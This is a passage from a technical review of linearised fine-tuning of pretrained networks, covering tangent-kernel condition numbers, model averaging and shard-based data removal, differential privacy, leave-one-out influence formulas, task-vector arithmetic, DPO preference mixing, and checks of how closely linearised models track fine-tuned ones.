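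| Penalty λ | Length of the displacement | KL divergence | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.540 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.578 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.545 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.320 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that the penalty brings the two models closer without much loss of accuracy. Its effect on linearity is small. At λ = 10 the displacement is 7.5 times shorter than without a penalty, so a remainder that grows with the square of the displacement should be about 56 times smaller. But the KL divergence falls by only a fifth, and weak penalties raise it slightly. A divergence of 0.43 arises, for example, when one model gives a category a probability of 95% and the other gives it 54%.

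The linearised model may be responsible for part of the remaining divergence. If it trained without the penalty, as in the proof, it could move away from a network that the penalty was holding back. The results were better on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Setting λ = 10 cut the divergence there from 0.210 to 0.138 with almost no change in accuracy, but λ = 50 reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 74.6%.

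### Predicting results from the kernel's condition number

If fine-tuning is close to linear, the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights should contain some information about the result before training starts. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues compute this kernel for 32 random training examples, add σ = 0.0001 to its eigenvalues and take the condition number. On Yelp, a large set of reviews, this took about four minutes, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

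Across datasets, accuracy after training tended to be lower when the condition number was higher, but within a dataset the condition number barely predicted accuracy. The table covers four choices of which weights to train with LoRA.

| Dataset | Range of condition numbers | Range of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 to 11,618 | 73.2% to 73.4% |
| SST-2 | 451 to 6,792 | 82.7% to 83.6% |
| Yelp | 39 to 4,167 | 88.2% to 88.2% |
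| IMDb (film reviews) | 10 to 5,899 | 89.5% to 89.6% |

On IMDb, changing which weights were trained changed the condition number by a factor of 600 but accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. On Yelp, the choice with the highest condition number was the most accurate, though only by a few hundredths of a point. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues argue that only choices with the same kind and number of trainable weights are comparable, because σ should change with the model's complexity. This restriction makes the condition number much less useful for deciding which weights to train.

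Their theory doesn't predict the correlation across datasets either. The smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, so the condition number mostly measures the largest one. In their bounds on the training error, a near-zero smallest eigenvalue makes the upper bound almost uninformative, and a larger top eigenvalue only reduces the lower bound. The correlation may instead arise because some datasets are harder than others.

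The same test on two small text-generating models gave mixed results. For GPT-2, the ranking of three datasets by condition number matched their ranking by accuracy. For OPT-125M, IMDb had the lowest condition number of four datasets, at 210, but accuracy on it was only 70.0%, compared with 82.1% on Yelp, which had a condition number of 310.

### Larger models and longer training

Some recent methods assume linearity for much larger models. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* cites the two studies above as its empirical support for this assumption in pretrained language models. It applies its method to Llama 2 7B, which has more than 50 times as many weights as RoBERTa-base, and trains on up to 100,000 examples, while those studies used a few dozen or a few hundred.

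On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method reached 56.1%, against 52.2% for the best competing LoRA variant. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it led by only 0.3 points. These results show that the starting values are useful, but they are weak evidence that the fine-tuned model stayed linear. Good starting directions can help a nonlinear model too. The method also matches the first gradient step of full fine-tuning, and that match doesn't depend on the linear approximation holding later.

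*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning with less memory, checks this more directly on a larger model. Its theoretical results are for the kernel regime, and it presents measurements on Llama 3 8B as validation that fine-tuning is close enough to that regime.

Longer runs are probably harder to approximate with a single linear model. The 16-example runs by Malladi and colleagues on two-category tasks took about 1,000 steps, and their theorem assumes a fixed number of steps. In the pretraining experiments of Abreu and colleagues, even the runs with the largest batches used a series of linear models.

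Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers, can be a non-convex problem even when the model is linearised. Suppose there are two possible answers with rewards of 1 and 0, and z is the score of the better one minus the score of the other. The expected reward is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped curve that is neither convex nor concave, so maximising it is a non-convex problem.

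## What does a linear model make possible, and at what price?

A linearised model is usually somewhat less accurate than a fully fine-tuned one, and it takes longer to run. But its output changes in proportion to the displacement of its weights from their pretrained values, so one can average, subtract and analyse trained models with exact formulas. A linear probe offers many of the same benefits with much less computation, so the gains below favour linearising only where they exceed a probe's.

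### Averaging separately trained models

Suppose S teams each train a linearised model on their own part of a dataset, and team i ends with displacement Δ_i. The average of their outputs is

(1/S) Σ_i [f(x; θ0) + J(x)Δ_i] = f(x; θ0) + J(x)·[(1/S) Σ_i Δ_i]

The right side is a single linearised model whose displacement is the average of the teams' displacements. Its predictions exactly equal the average of all S models' outputs. The same holds for any weighted average whose coefficients add up to one. All the teams must linearise around the same pretrained point, including the weights of any new final layer, because otherwise their Jacobians differ.

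Averaging the weights of ordinary networks has no such guarantee. In the network a·b·x with target 3 at x = 1, the displacements (2, 0) and (0, 2) from a = b = 1 both give 3. Their average, (1, 1), gives 4 in the real network and 3 in the linearised one.

Liu and colleagues split each of their seven image datasets at random into 10, 25 or 50 shards. They trained the last attention block of their transformer separately on each shard and averaged the resulting weights. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary fine-tuning, which produces a "model soup". The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

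| Shards | Linearised block, averaged | Ordinary block, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| No sharding | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 81.3 | 72.2 |
| 25 | 78.5 | 65.5 |
| 50 | 75.7 | 62.2 |

Stanford Cars, Aircraft and CUB-200 account for nine tenths of the linearised model's lead over the soup at 50 shards. On Stanford Cars, the linearised model scored 41.5% and the soup scored 8.4%. The gap was much smaller on Caltech-256, which resembles ImageNet, where the linearised model scored 93.3% and the soup scored 90.8%.

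Sharding still lowers the linearised model's accuracy by 8.6 points, because averaging the shards' solutions doesn't give the solution for the whole dataset. For example, suppose the output should rise by 1 for one of the two similar images from earlier and fall by 1 for the other. Their kernel has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. Training on both images without a penalty achieves this exactly. If each image is in its own shard, one model raises the two outputs by 1 and 0.9, and the other lowers them by 0.9 and 1. The averaged model changes them by only 0.05 and −0.05, so it hardly distinguishes the images.

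Stanford Cars has about 8,100 training photographs of 196 car models, so each of 50 shards has fewer photographs than there are car models. Photographs of similar cars therefore mostly end up in different shards, which probably explains why accuracy on this dataset fell from 67.2% to 41.5%.

A linear probe trained on the whole dataset averaged 81.6%, slightly more than the linearised block with 10 shards. Probes are linear, so they can also be averaged exactly. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with averaged probes, so it is unclear from their results how much of the benefit comes from linearising the attention block.

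### Removing training data

Averaging over shards also makes it possible to delete training data from a trained model. To remove a shard, one subtracts its displacement from the total and averages the rest. The result is exactly the model that training would have produced without that shard.

Liu and colleagues could remove 25 of 50 shards with a loss of 4.0 points of accuracy. Their method beat SISA, an earlier sharding method, by 11.0 points on average. Storing the 50 displacements separately takes about twice as much memory as the whole network, even though each covers only the last block.

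Deleting whole shards works only for a few requests. If people ask to remove 35 random examples, about half of the 50 shards will contain at least one of them. The alternative is to retrain each affected shard without the deleted examples, which takes about a fiftieth as much computation per shard as retraining on the whole dataset. Removing half of the dataset in this way lowered accuracy by 6.2 points.

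The guarantee comes from sharding and does not require linearity. Removing a shard's weights from an average of ordinary networks also eliminates the deleted examples' influence on the remaining model. Linearising helps because it makes the averaged model much more accurate.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one example. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if including any one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The factor e^ε is 2.7 at ε = 1 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8.

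The usual method for training with differential privacy, DP-SGD, shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. Neither step requires a convex loss, so the privacy guarantee is the same for ordinary networks. Convexity matters for accuracy, because the theoretical guarantees on how well noisy training works are stronger when the loss is convex.

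Liu and colleagues trained different parts of the last attention block with DP-SGD. The table gives test accuracies in percent. The final layer has only one result per setting because training it alone gives a linear probe, which linearisation doesn't change.

| Trained weights | CUB-200, ε = 1, linearised | CUB-200, ε = 1, ordinary | Stanford Cars, ε = 8, linearised | Stanford Cars, ε = 8, ordinary |
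|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole last block | 46.3 | 11.0 | 26.8 | 16.6 |
| Its biases only | 44.5 | 41.9 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| Its layer-normalisation weights only | 46.7 | 45.9 | 27.2 | 27.0 |
| Final layer only (linear probe) | 44.9 | 44.9 | 26.2 | 26.2 |

Under differential privacy at ε = 1, linearising the whole block raised accuracy on CUB-200 from 11.0% to 46.3%, but a linear probe reached 44.9%, so most of the gain came from avoiding a bad way of training with noise. Across both datasets and three privacy levels, the best linearised option beat the probe by at most 1.8 points, and on Stanford Cars at ε = 1 the probe was the most accurate option. Without privacy, linearising the last block beat the probe by 9.8 points on Stanford Cars, so the noise removes most of the advantage.

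One reason is that DP-SGD adds noise to every trained weight. The last block has about 12.6 million weights, while the final layer for CUB-200 has about 205,000, so the noise vector is about eight times as long when the block is trained. In an ordinary network, this noise also disturbs the features, which probably explains the very low score of 11.0%.

### What would the model predict without one example?

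For squared loss, a formula gives a linearised model's prediction for each training example as if that example had been left out. It needs no retraining. Take a model with one output, trained on all the examples with penalty λ, and pick an example x with target y. Define its leverage as

h = J(x)(JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹J(x)ᵀ

The closed-form solution is linear in the targets, so raising y by 1 raises the model's prediction for x by h.

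Now let p be the prediction for x from a model trained without this example. Put the example back into the training set with p as its target. The model already predicts p, so the new loss term is zero, its lowest possible value, and the solution doesn't change. Changing the target from p to the true value y then raises the prediction by h(y − p):

f_lin(x) = p + h(y − p)

Subtracting both sides from y and rearranging gives

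y − p = (y − f_lin(x)) / (1 − h)

An example's leave-one-out error is its training error divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. The leverages are the diagonal entries of K(K + λI)⁻¹, so one matrix inversion gives every leave-one-out error. With several outputs, h becomes a small matrix and the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of I − h.

For the two similar images with λ = 0.1, each leverage is 0.725. If both outputs should rise by 1, the training error on each image is 0.05 and the leave-one-out error is 0.05/0.275, or 0.18. If one image has the wrong label, so that its output should apparently fall by 1, the training errors rise to 0.5 and the leave-one-out errors to 1.82. Because the two images have equal errors, we can't tell which label is wrong, but with more correctly labelled neighbours, the mislabelled image would have a larger leave-one-out error than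 the others.

The same argument gives the effect on any other input. Removing the example (x, y) changes the prediction for x′ by

−[(y − f_lin(x)) / (1 − h)]·J(x′)(JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹J(x)ᵀ

An example has a large influence if the model fits it badly, if few other examples resemble it, or if its gradient is similar to that of the new input. When both outputs should rise by 1, removing one image lowers the prediction for the other from 0.95 to 0.91.

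Achille and colleagues estimate these changes for image classifiers by approximating the large inverse with K-FAC, the preconditioner from training. Their printed formula for the change in the weights leaves out the example's error, so an example that the model fits perfectly would appear to matter as much as one it fits badly.

*DIVA* (Dukler, Achille and colleagues, 2021) uses the leave-one-out error to improve datasets. It gives each training example an adjustable weight in the loss and calculates how the leave-one-out error changes with each weight. If raising an example's weight would increase the error, the example is probably harmful.

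The method was tested on six image datasets in which 20% of the labels had been replaced with random ones. Given one mislabelled and one correctly labelled example, it ranked the mislabelled one as more harmful 90–99% of the time, depending on the dataset. On the original datasets, adjusting the weights of the training examples lowered the test error by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. The weights were adjusted for only one to three steps, because more steps can overfit the leave-one-out error.

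These experiments linearised only the final layer of a ResNet-34, so they show what a linear probe can do. Linearising more layers might improve the results, but Dukler and colleagues did not test this.

### Using the linear model to explain a real network

The leave-one-out formula is exact for the linearised model. It is only an approximation for an ordinary fine-tuned network, and people often want to know which examples shaped that network.

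The network a·b·x shows how linear estimates of a training example's effect can be wrong. Suppose both weights start at 1, and full fine-tuning with a tiny penalty on the displacement fits one example, x = 1 with target 3. Both weights rise to about 1.73. Without the example, only the penalty remains, so the weights stay at 1 and the output is 1. The example's true effect on the output is therefore 2. Multiplying the change in the weights by the Jacobian gives an estimate of 2.54 at the fine-tuned weights and 1.46 at the pretrained weights.

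In practice, training also stops before reaching a minimum, and its result depends on the random order of the batches. Removing an example from an ordinary network's training data can therefore change the result for reasons that have little to do with that example.

How far to trust such an explanation depends on the task, because after-the-fact linearisation recovered most of the improvement from fine-tuning on some of the language tasks Malladi and colleagues tested, but much less on others.

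For images, *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* cites the accuracy of kernel regression as grounds for using pretrained kernels to value training examples. This is indirect evidence, because two models can be equally accurate while relying on different training examples. A stronger test is to remove examples, retrain the real network several times and compare the average change with the predicted change.

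### Estimating uncertainty

The Laplace approximation estimates a model's uncertainty by treating the loss around its minimum as quadratic, which gives a normal distribution over the weights. For a linearised model with squared loss, the loss is exactly quadratic, so the distribution is exact if the targets have normally distributed noise and the penalty reflects prior knowledge about the weights. With noise of variance 1, the variance of the output at x is J(x)(JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹J(x)ᵀ, the same expression as the leverage. In the two-weight example with λ = 0.1, training on x = 1 reduces the variance there from 20 to 0.95, and at x = 2 from 80 to 3.8, so the model is less certain further from its data. With cross-entropy the distribution is only approximate, because the curvature changes with the predictions. For real networks the curvature matrix is too large to invert, and Porrello and colleagues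 list Laplace approximations among the established uses of K-FAC, which approximates such matrices. Immer and colleagues concluded that predictions with sampled weights should come from the linearised model.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

The weight displacement from fine-tuning on one task is also called a task vector. Adding the task vectors of several tasks to the pretrained weights can produce a single model that handles all of them, and subtracting a task vector can make the model worse at that task.

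In an ordinary network, task vectors interfere in two ways. They interact with each other, as in a·b·x, where the displacements (1, 0) and (0, 1) each raise the output at x = 1 by 1 but together raise it by 3. Each vector also changes the outputs on the other tasks' inputs. Linearising removes the interaction, because the output of the combined model is

f(x; θ0) + J(x)Δ1 + J(x)Δ2

But the term J(x)Δ2 is generally not zero when x belongs to task 1, so the other kind of interference remains.

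Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added the task vectors of their eight image tasks, scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 that they chose on held-out data. The table gives the average percent accuracy over the eight tasks.

| CLIP model | Pretrained | Ordinary task vectors added | Linearised task vectors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smallest) | 48.4 | 71.4 | 76.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2 | 75.5 | 81.3 |
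| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 64.4 | 85.1 | 88.5 |

By the earlier estimate, linearised training loses about 1–3 points on each task separately. Combining the tasks gains 3.4 to 5.8 points, which more than makes up for that loss.

The gain depends on the pretraining. With a ViT-B/16 pretrained only on ImageNet's labels, the combined linearised model scored 41.8% and the ordinary one 54.9%. The linearised model kept more of its accuracy on separate tasks after combining, but that accuracy was too low to begin with. Starting from random weights, linearised training of the smallest model averaged 27.8% on separate tasks and only 3.8% after combining. Linearity is therefore not enough, and the pretrained network must also have largely separate gradients for different tasks.

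There is some evidence that the eigenfunctions of the pretrained tangent kernel are separated by task. For example, the eigenfunctions the model uses for satellite images are much larger on satellite images than on photographs of cars. If each task's eigenfunctions were zero outside that task, adding the task vectors would cause no interference.

Subtracting task vectors also worked better with linearised training. In tests that subtracted one vector at a time and kept at least 95% of the model's original accuracy on ImageNet, the largest model's average accuracy on the subtracted tasks fell from 64.4% to 7.9% with linearised training and to 18.0% with ordinary task vectors. Subtracting a task vector pushes the outputs away from the right answers, whereas removing a shard of training data restores the model that would have existed without it.

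### A penalty against interference

Porrello and colleagues reduce the remaining interference with a penalty during linearised training. Adding a new displacement Δ changes the output on another task's input x by J(x)Δ. Averaging the squared length of this change over that task's n examples gives

(1/n) Σ_x ‖J(x)Δ‖² = ΔᵀGΔ, where G = (1/n) Σ_x J(x)ᵀJ(x)

The team training the new task needs only the matrix G, not the other task's data. G has one row and one column per weight, so they approximate it with K-FAC's two small matrices per layer. They also merge the matrices of all the other tasks into one pair per layer, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Computing the matrices for all eight tasks took four minutes. Sharing them avoids sharing the data, but it gives no formal privacy guarantee such as differential privacy.

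The table gives combined accuracy (%) on the same eight tasks, with the best scaling factor for each method. The methods in the last two rows train only the attention layers of an ordinary network, which keeps fine-tuning closer to linear.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fully fine-tuned models | 90.9 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, combined | 73.5 | 77.0 | 84.5 |
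| Linearised training | 78.8 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Linearised training with the penalty | 86.0 | 88.3 | 91.6 |
| Attention layers only | 78.2 | 80.4 | 88.2 |
| Attention layers only with the penalty | 83.1 | 84.3 | 89.9 |

The penalty improves accuracy more than linearising does. Training only the attention layers comes within two points of linearised training when neither uses the penalty, and adding the penalty to attention-only training is enough to beat unpenalised linearised training on every model. When both methods use the penalty, linearised training is still 1.7 to 4.0 points more accurate. It also needs more memory, peaking at 12.9 gigabytes compared with 8.3 for attention-only training.

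The linearised models are much less sensitive to the scaling factor. Adding ordinary task vectors at full strength cut the smallest model's accuracy to 32.0%, below the pretrained model's 48.4%. The linearised model with the penalty scored 85.8% at full strength, close to its score with the best factor. This is useful when no held-out data is available for tuning the factor.

The gains were smaller for language. On six text classification tasks with T5-base, a text model, the combined accuracy was 75.7% with full fine-tuning, 76.9% with linearised training and 78.7% with the penalty added. Separate models averaged 85.9%.

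### Mixing preferences in a language model

Erdogan applies the same idea to the way a language model answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Training on a mixture of preferences fixes one balance between them. Erdogan instead trains one displacement for helpfulness and another for verbosity, so a user can choose the balance afterwards:

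Δ = c1·Δ_helpful + c2·Δ_verbosity

The experiments use Llama 3.2 1B, with 6,000 pairs for each preference. The table shows how accuracy changes as c2 rises and c1 stays at 1. Accuracy is the percentage of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher average probability.

| c2 | Helpfulness, linearised | Helpfulness, ordinary | Verbosity, linearised | Verbosity, ordinary |
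|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.5 | 79.8 | 30.7 | 28.1 |
| 0.5 | 79.7 | 41.4 | 34.3 | 47.1 |
| 2 | 77.3 | 44.0 | 40.6 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 73.9 | 44.9 | 41.9 | 43.7 |

Adding half of the verbosity displacement to the ordinary model cuts its helpfulness accuracy almost in half. The linearised model's accuracy changes gradually and drops by less than five points over the whole range. But neither model learned the verbosity preference well, since every verbosity score is below the 50% expected from guessing.

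Erdogan also had another model rate the generated answers to 100 prompts, but these ratings look unreliable because the helpfulness score for ordinary DPO with c1 = 1 and c2 = 0 is 31.5 in one set of results and 50.5 in another. The study covers one small model and two preferences, and Erdogan notes that larger tests are needed.

Linearising doesn't make DPO convex in general. If both responses are one word long, the loss depends only on the difference between their scores, which is linear in the displacement, so the loss is convex. In longer responses, the softmax for each later word depends on the words before it, so the softmax terms no longer cancel between the two responses, and those from the rejected response can make the loss non-convex. The effects of displacements on the linearised scores still add exactly, but training may not reach a unique minimum.

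### Which guarantees survive in the real network?

Loading θ0 + Δ into the original network after training avoids the linearised model's slower inference, but the guarantees about outputs no longer hold. The averaged model stops matching the average of the separate models, mixed displacements start to interact, and the formulas for leave-one-out errors and uncertainty become approximations. The mismatch between the linearised model and the original network is small for short displacements and grows quickly for longer ones.

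Guarantees about how training produced the weights still hold when those weights are used in the original network. If DP-SGD made the displacement from the pretrained weights private, any later use of it that doesn't return to the training data is private too. A removed shard also has no influence on the remaining weights, whichever network uses them. But the original network's accuracy has to be measured again, because linearised training did not optimise it.

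The other guarantees hold only if the linearised model makes the predictions, which takes up to about three times as much computation as using the original network. This is much less than running 50 separate networks and averaging their outputs, but for a single model trained on one task, the only benefit of the extra computation is the exact formulas.

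## How can one check whether the linearised model behaves like the fine-tuned network?

How closely a linearised model must follow the fine-tuned network depends on what one wants to do with it. There are three useful standards, from strongest to weakest:

- Matching outputs: the two models give nearly the same output on every input.
- Matching accuracy: the two models get the same share of a test set right.
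- Matching order: the two models rank a set of tasks, pretrained models or training choices in the same order.

Doing worst on the same task as the fine-tuned network is a weaker standard than matching its accuracy, and the linearised model can meet the first but fail the second. For example, if the linearised model scores 60%, 50% and 40% on three tasks and the network scores 90%, 80% and 70%, both do worst on the third task, but their accuracies differ by 30 points on every task. The invented example below shows how two models can match in accuracy but not in outputs.

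| Invented test image | Correct category | Fine-tuned network | Linearised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 | dog | dog | dog |
| 3 | cat | cat | dog |
| 4 | dog | cat | dog |

Both models score 75%, but they agree on only two of the four images because each gets a different image wrong. Two models that are each 95% accurate can disagree on up to 10% of inputs.

Equally accurate classifiers can differ in how closely they match a real network's confidence. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) built kernel classifiers to explain networks after training, using gradients at the trained weights instead of the pretrained ones. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, two of these classifiers were each 0.30 points less accurate than the network. The researchers ranked the test images by each model's confidence in the correct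 category and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with the network was 0.776 for one classifier and 0.407 for the other, which means they put about 89% and 70% of image pairs, respectively, in the same order as the network.

The linearised model needs to behave like the fine-tuned network only when it serves as a proxy for that network, which is the one people will use. If the linearised model makes the predictions itself, it only has to be accurate. Its formulas for leave-one-out errors and for averaging models are exact whatever the fine-tuned network does.

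### Checks before training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a criterion that needs only the starting weights and the training set. "Lazy training" is their name for kernel behaviour. They compare how fast the loss falls with how fast the Jacobian changes. For one small gradient step on a loss F with learning rate η,

relative fall in the loss ≈ η‖∇F‖² / F

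relative change in the Jacobian ≤ η‖∇F‖·‖H‖ / ‖J‖

Here J is the Jacobian on the training set, H holds the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and the size of each is the most it can stretch a vector of length one. With squared loss, the loss falls much faster than the Jacobian changes if

R = ‖Y − f0‖·‖H‖ / ‖J‖²

is much smaller than 1. The ratio is the initial error times the size of the second derivatives, divided by the squared size of the Jacobian.

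For the network a·b·x at a = b = 1 and x = 1, the second derivatives have size 1 and the squared size of the Jacobian is 2. A target of 1.2 gives R = 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1, and a target of 3 gives R = 2 × 1/2 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step cuts the loss by about 4% for both targets, but changes the Jacobian by 0.2% for the target of 1.2 and by 2% for the target of 3.

Widening the network lowers R. With a hundred products scaled by one tenth, the second derivatives shrink to 0.1 and the Jacobian keeps its size, so R for the target of 3 falls from 1 to 0.1. Chizat and colleagues show that rescaling the output has the same effect without widening the network. If we subtract the single pair's starting output and multiply the result by 10, the second derivatives grow by a factor of 10 and the squared Jacobian by a factor of 100, so R is again 0.1.

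A model can have a low R and still be inaccurate. Chizat and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from random weights and pushed them into the linear region by multiplying their outputs by 10 million. A widened VGG-11 reached 61.7% accuracy in that region, compared with 89.7% with ordinary training, and a widened ResNet reached 56.7%, compared with 91.0%.

A high R doesn't rule out linear behaviour either, because a low R is sufficient but not necessary for it. For example, if f(x) = (a + 10c²)x and c starts at zero, the gradient for c is zero, so c never moves and training is exactly linear. Yet at x = 1, an initial error of 1 gives R = 20.

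R also describes the start of training better than the end. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues prove that after K steps the outputs of the real and linearised networks differ by at most about K²R times the initial error. The gap can never exceed twice the initial error, so in the example with R = 0.1 this limit becomes useless within ten steps. Long runs also depend on the error patterns that shrink most slowly. R divides by the squared size of the Jacobian, which is the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, whereas the condition from Bartlett and colleagues, which covers the whole of training, uses the smallest. If the condition number is 1,000, dividing by the smallest eigenvalue instead raises an R of 0.01 to 10.

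‖H‖ is hard to compute for a large network. Instead, one can take a single small gradient step and measure the two relative changes directly on a sample of inputs.

One can also measure the kernel's alignment with the labels before training. This alignment is proportional to yᵀKy for labels y of 1 and −1. For the two similar images from earlier, yᵀKy is 3.8 if they share a label and 0.2 if their labels differ. High alignment favours linearised training, but it doesn't show that the real network's kernel will stay fixed. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ran experiments with labels that depend on one direction in pixel space, and networks beat their linearisations by a wide margin even on the directions best aligned with the kernel.

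Comparing the new task with the pretraining task is the easiest check, but the least precise. The linearised ResNet-50 did worst relative to full fine-tuning on the datasets least similar to ImageNet, but it still recovered 62% of the fine-tuning gain on chest X-rays. There is no agreed way to measure how similar two tasks are, so one can use this check to decide where to test more carefully, but not to accept or reject a linear model.

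### Checks after training

After fine-tuning, one can measure directly how far the network moved outside the linear region. The table shows two such measurements for a·b·x at x = 1, next to the value of R from before training.

| Check | Target 1.2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|
| R, before training | 0.1 | 1 |
| Output difference between f and f_lin at the fine-tuned weights, as a share of the change that fine-tuning made | 5% | 27% |
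| Increase in the tangent kernel | 20% | 200% |

The most direct test of after-the-fact linearisation is the difference between the linearised model's outputs and the fine-tuned network's. The test should use inputs from outside the training set, and dividing the difference by the change in outputs from fine-tuning allows comparisons between tasks. For classifiers, it also helps to compare predicted probabilities, because adding the same number to every score changes the outputs but not the probabilities. A small difference in scores can also change the predicted category if two categories are nearly tied. The test provides little evidence about linearised training, which would have produced a different weight displacement.

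The length of the displacement is easier to compute than the output difference, but it is a poor substitute. In Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' penalty experiments on SST-2, setting λ = 0.5 cut the displacement from 2.52 to 0.70 but raised the output difference from 2.79 to 3.33.

A change in the kernel shows that the features moved, but it can combine growth and rotation. If every entry triples, the model learns faster but in the same order. If only some entries grow, the kernel also rotates, and the model learns some functions faster relative to others. In the earlier network with two inputs, the kernel's diagonal went from (2, 2) to (6, 2), which is partly growth and partly rotation. Uniform growth does not affect the cosine similarity between the old and new kernels, which is 1 when every entry triples and 0.89 in this example. A rotation may be harmless if it affects only patterns that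 are irrelevant to the labels.

For networks with ReLUs, Chizat and colleagues use a check that takes less computation: the share of neurons that are active for the same inputs before and after training. They treat values near 100% as strong evidence of linear behaviour. But if a ReLU is placed between the two layers of a·b·x, it stays active at x = 1 throughout training to the target of 3, even though the kernel triples. A high share therefore doesn't prove that the network behaves linearly, although a low share is a clear warning that it may not.

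The share of the fine-tuning gain that the linearised model recovers measures only accuracy, though that is what most users care about. It is unreliable when the gain is small and misleadingly high when the fine-tuned network was poorly trained.

The results of all these checks depend on the test inputs. Engel and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 after putting a yellow square on a tenth of the training images and giving those images a false label. They built a kernel classifier from the network's last-layer features. Its accuracy was 3.5 points below the network's on normal test images and 81 points below on images with the square, so it mostly failed to copy the network's response to the square. A classifier that used gradients from the whole network stayed within half a point of the network's accuracy on both kinds of image.

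### Why the thresholds are arbitrary

No theorem establishes how small R must be or how much the kernel may change. The formal definition of kernel behaviour that Malladi and colleagues use has only approximate equalities, so they had to choose their cut-offs by hand.

Only 8 of the 14 tasks that Malladi and colleagues tested met all three criteria, and stricter cut-offs would lower that number. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of current theory, still describes language model fine-tuning as nearly linear and cites their work among its evidence.

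A more meaningful baseline is the disagreement between two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed. If the linearised model disagrees with a fine-tuned network on 4% of inputs, and two fine-tuned networks also disagree with each other on 4%, the linearised model approximates the network as well as another run would. If the two networks disagree on only 1%, the linearised model is a clearly worse approximation.

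### Predicting training time

For some uses, the linearised model only needs to roughly resemble the fine-tuned network. In *Predicting Training Time Without Training*, Zancato, Achille and colleagues (2020) used the linearised model to estimate how many steps fine-tuning would take. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet, on tasks with five categories and up to 150 images per category.

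Their method simulates how the outputs on the training set change, instead of the weights. With 750 images and five categories there are 3,750 outputs, compared with about 11 million weights in ResNet-18. The tangent kernel and the current slope of the loss determine the change at each step. For training on random batches, the simulation adds noise that is smaller for larger batches and shrinks as the loss falls. When they kept the noise constant, the simulated error settled above zero, while the real error reached zero. To account for momentum m, the simulation replaces the learning rate η with η/(1 − m), so a rate of 0.001 with momentum 0.9 acts like a rate of 0.01.

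Training time here means the first step at which the loss comes within a given margin of its final value. In 95% of cases, the predicted training time was within 13% of the true value for gradient descent on the full training set, and within 20% for random batches. The prediction took 30 to 45 times less computation time than training. The table gives the error in steps for runs of 150 steps on the full training set, averaged over seven datasets.

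| Margin | Error with a low learning rate | Error with a high learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.6 steps | 2.6 steps |
| 10% | 6.1 steps | 7.3 steps |
| 1% | 7.6 steps | 13.9 steps |

The errors were largest for the slow final phase at a high learning rate, where the linear approximation is least reliable. They were also slightly higher with more training data. They were consistently higher on a dataset of surface textures, which Zancato and colleagues attribute to its distance from ImageNet.

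These results don't show that the linearised model matched the network closely. Zancato and colleagues found that the weights of the two models could follow very different paths even when their outputs agreed. With cross-entropy, the predicted and real loss curves sometimes differed too. The predicted training time could still be right, because the method measures each curve against its own final value, so a simulated loss can settle at the wrong level and still give the right time. The tasks were also small, and linearised models usually do best on small tasks.

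The same approach can estimate the effect of collecting more data. For squared loss, the kernel's eigenvalues follow a regular pattern, so Zancato and colleagues could extrapolate them from a sample. From 1,000 images they correctly predicted that training on 4,000 would be slower, including the slow final phase. Their predictions for training on 1,000 images from a sample of 100 were less accurate.

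### Choosing which pretrained model to fine-tune

When the goal is to choose between pretrained models, linearised models only need to rank them in the same order as fine-tuning would. In *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning*, Deshpande, Achille and colleagues (2021) collected 30 image classifiers trained on eight datasets, including ones of food, aerial photographs and landmarks. They wanted to find the best one for a new task without fine-tuning them all.

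They scored each model by kernel alignment. For every pair of training images, they computed the similarity of the two gradients and assigned a label score of 1 if the images were in the same category or −1 if they weren't. The model's score is the correlation between the gradient similarities and the label scores. It doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradients, which varies between models. They justify the score by noting that, in linearised training, high alignment makes the loss fall faster at the start, and a bound on the test error is smaller when the labels lie along the kernel's leading eigenvectors. They don't treat the bound as a guarantee, because its proof covers very wide networks with random weights.

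Deshpande and colleagues also tried replacing the gradients in the score with the features below the final layer, which takes less computation. With either score, the best model was on average among the first seven choices, whereas trying 30 models in random order would take 15.5 attempts on average. The table shows the computation required, in multiples of the time to fine-tune one ResNet-101 on the full training set.

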